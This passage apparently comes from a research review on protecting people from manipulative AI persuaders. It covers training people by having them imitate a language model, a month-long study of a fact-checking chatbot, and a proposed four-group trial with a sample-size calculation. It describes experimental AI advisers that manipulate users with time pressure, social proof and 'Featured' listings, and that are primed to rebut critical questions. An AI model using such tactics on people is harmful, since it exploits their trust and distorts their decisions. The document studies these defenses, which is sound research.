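Warnings need a program that watches every conversation. Training would spare people this if its effects lasted.

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) taught people how language models work by having them act as one. Participants predicted the next word, imitated sample answers and picked the reply that a scoring system would prefer. The tasks included some examples of persuasion and manipulation. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then encountered one of three AI persuaders. One asked for a donation to a children's charity, one asked for money without stating a cause, and one recommended hotels, some of them marked as "Featured".

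Training lowered the odds of persuasion by 42%. If half of the untrained people were persuaded, about 37% of the trained people would be. The result was barely statistically significant, and the data are also compatible with almost no effect.

This is one of the few experiments that included a legitimate persuader, a charity, and its appeal was also less successful with trained participants. Fan and colleagues argue that people did not simply become less generous. Among those who agreed to pay, trained participants gave the charity more than untrained ones did (an average of $72 against $63) and gave the malicious persuader less ($43 against $61). But these averages exclude everyone who refused. If training mainly deterred people who would have given the charity small sums, the average gift to the charity would rise even if nobody had become more discerning.

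Research on misinformation offers more reassurance about briefings of this kind. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which teaching people about manipulative techniques improved their discernment without making them distrust everything. They also cite five studies in which people learned to recognise emotional manipulation but got better at telling true from false only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Most of this work used fixed posts or headlines, which don't adapt to the reader as a chatbot does.

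### Whether the benefit lasts

Fan and colleagues tested people shortly after the training, and each warning experiment took place in one sitting. Rani and colleagues followed 67 people for a month. At each stage, participants judged whether news items, each a headline with an image, were real or AI-generated fakes. They discussed their verdicts with a chatbot designed to help them by presenting evidence and correcting their mistakes, then judged new items alone.

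People's accuracy was 21% higher with the chatbot's help. When they judged new items alone afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start, mainly because they missed more fakes. This suggests that they came to depend on the chatbot and lost some of their own skill.

The evidence that people lost skill is weaker than the evidence that they gained none. Participants also judged items alone before each conversation, and those scores did not change significantly over the month. If people had become worse at spotting fakes, both sets of unaided scores should have dropped. Tiredness at the end of a session, or a habit of relying on help that had just been available, could lower only the scores after the conversation. Each unaided test also had only four new items. The study does show fairly well that a month of being corrected taught people little that they could use by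 themselves.

That chatbot gave people answers, whereas a tool that asks questions leaves more of the work to the user and might teach more, as the 2023 comparison of questions with explanations would suggest. After a single session with the Iffy-Or-Not extension, some users said that they soon recognised the fallacies without help, and one expected to stop needing the extension, but nobody tested them later.

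### The comparison that is missing

In these experiments, researchers tested warnings, labels and training as defenses against a manipulative AI. No experiment gave people critical questions from an argumentation scheme while the AI was trying to manipulate them. AI Watchdog's prompts are the closest, but they were based on a suspected manipulative pattern and always appeared with the pattern's name. Researchers have tested scheme-based questions mainly for quality.

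A trial could close this gap by giving people the same advice with different kinds of help. For the Fund B message, it might have four groups:

| Group | What appears beside the message |
|---|---|
| No help | Nothing |
| Plain notice | Think carefully before you follow this advice |
| Warning | This message uses time pressure and an appeal to what others do |
| Critical question | Does anyone behind this recommendation gain if you buy? |

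The plain notice is a control, because any interruption might slow people down. If the question did no better than the notice, the question's content would add nothing.

Every participant would talk to one honest adviser and one manipulative adviser, in random order, about different funds. The program that writes the warnings and questions must receive only the conversation, with no label showing which adviser is which, so that the trial doesn't repeat DISARM's advantage. Participants would choose a fund with a small real payment at stake, and the main result would be each group's discernment.

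Two further variations would test the weakest points in the case for critical questions. In the first, only half of the participants would have an easy way to find the answer, such as a linked list of fees. In the second, some of the manipulative advisers would know the standard questions and have replies ready.

Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose the manipulative adviser succeeds with 30% of people in one group and 40% in another. Having an 80% chance of detecting that difference takes about

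*n* ≈ 7.84 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 353 people per group

Detecting a ten-point difference in discernment requires more people, roughly 600 per group, because the results with the honest adviser add noise. Four groups would need about 2,400 people, five times as many as the DISARM experiment, and the two variations would need even more. Inviting the same people back a month later to judge advice without help would show whether answering critical questions had taught them to ask their own.
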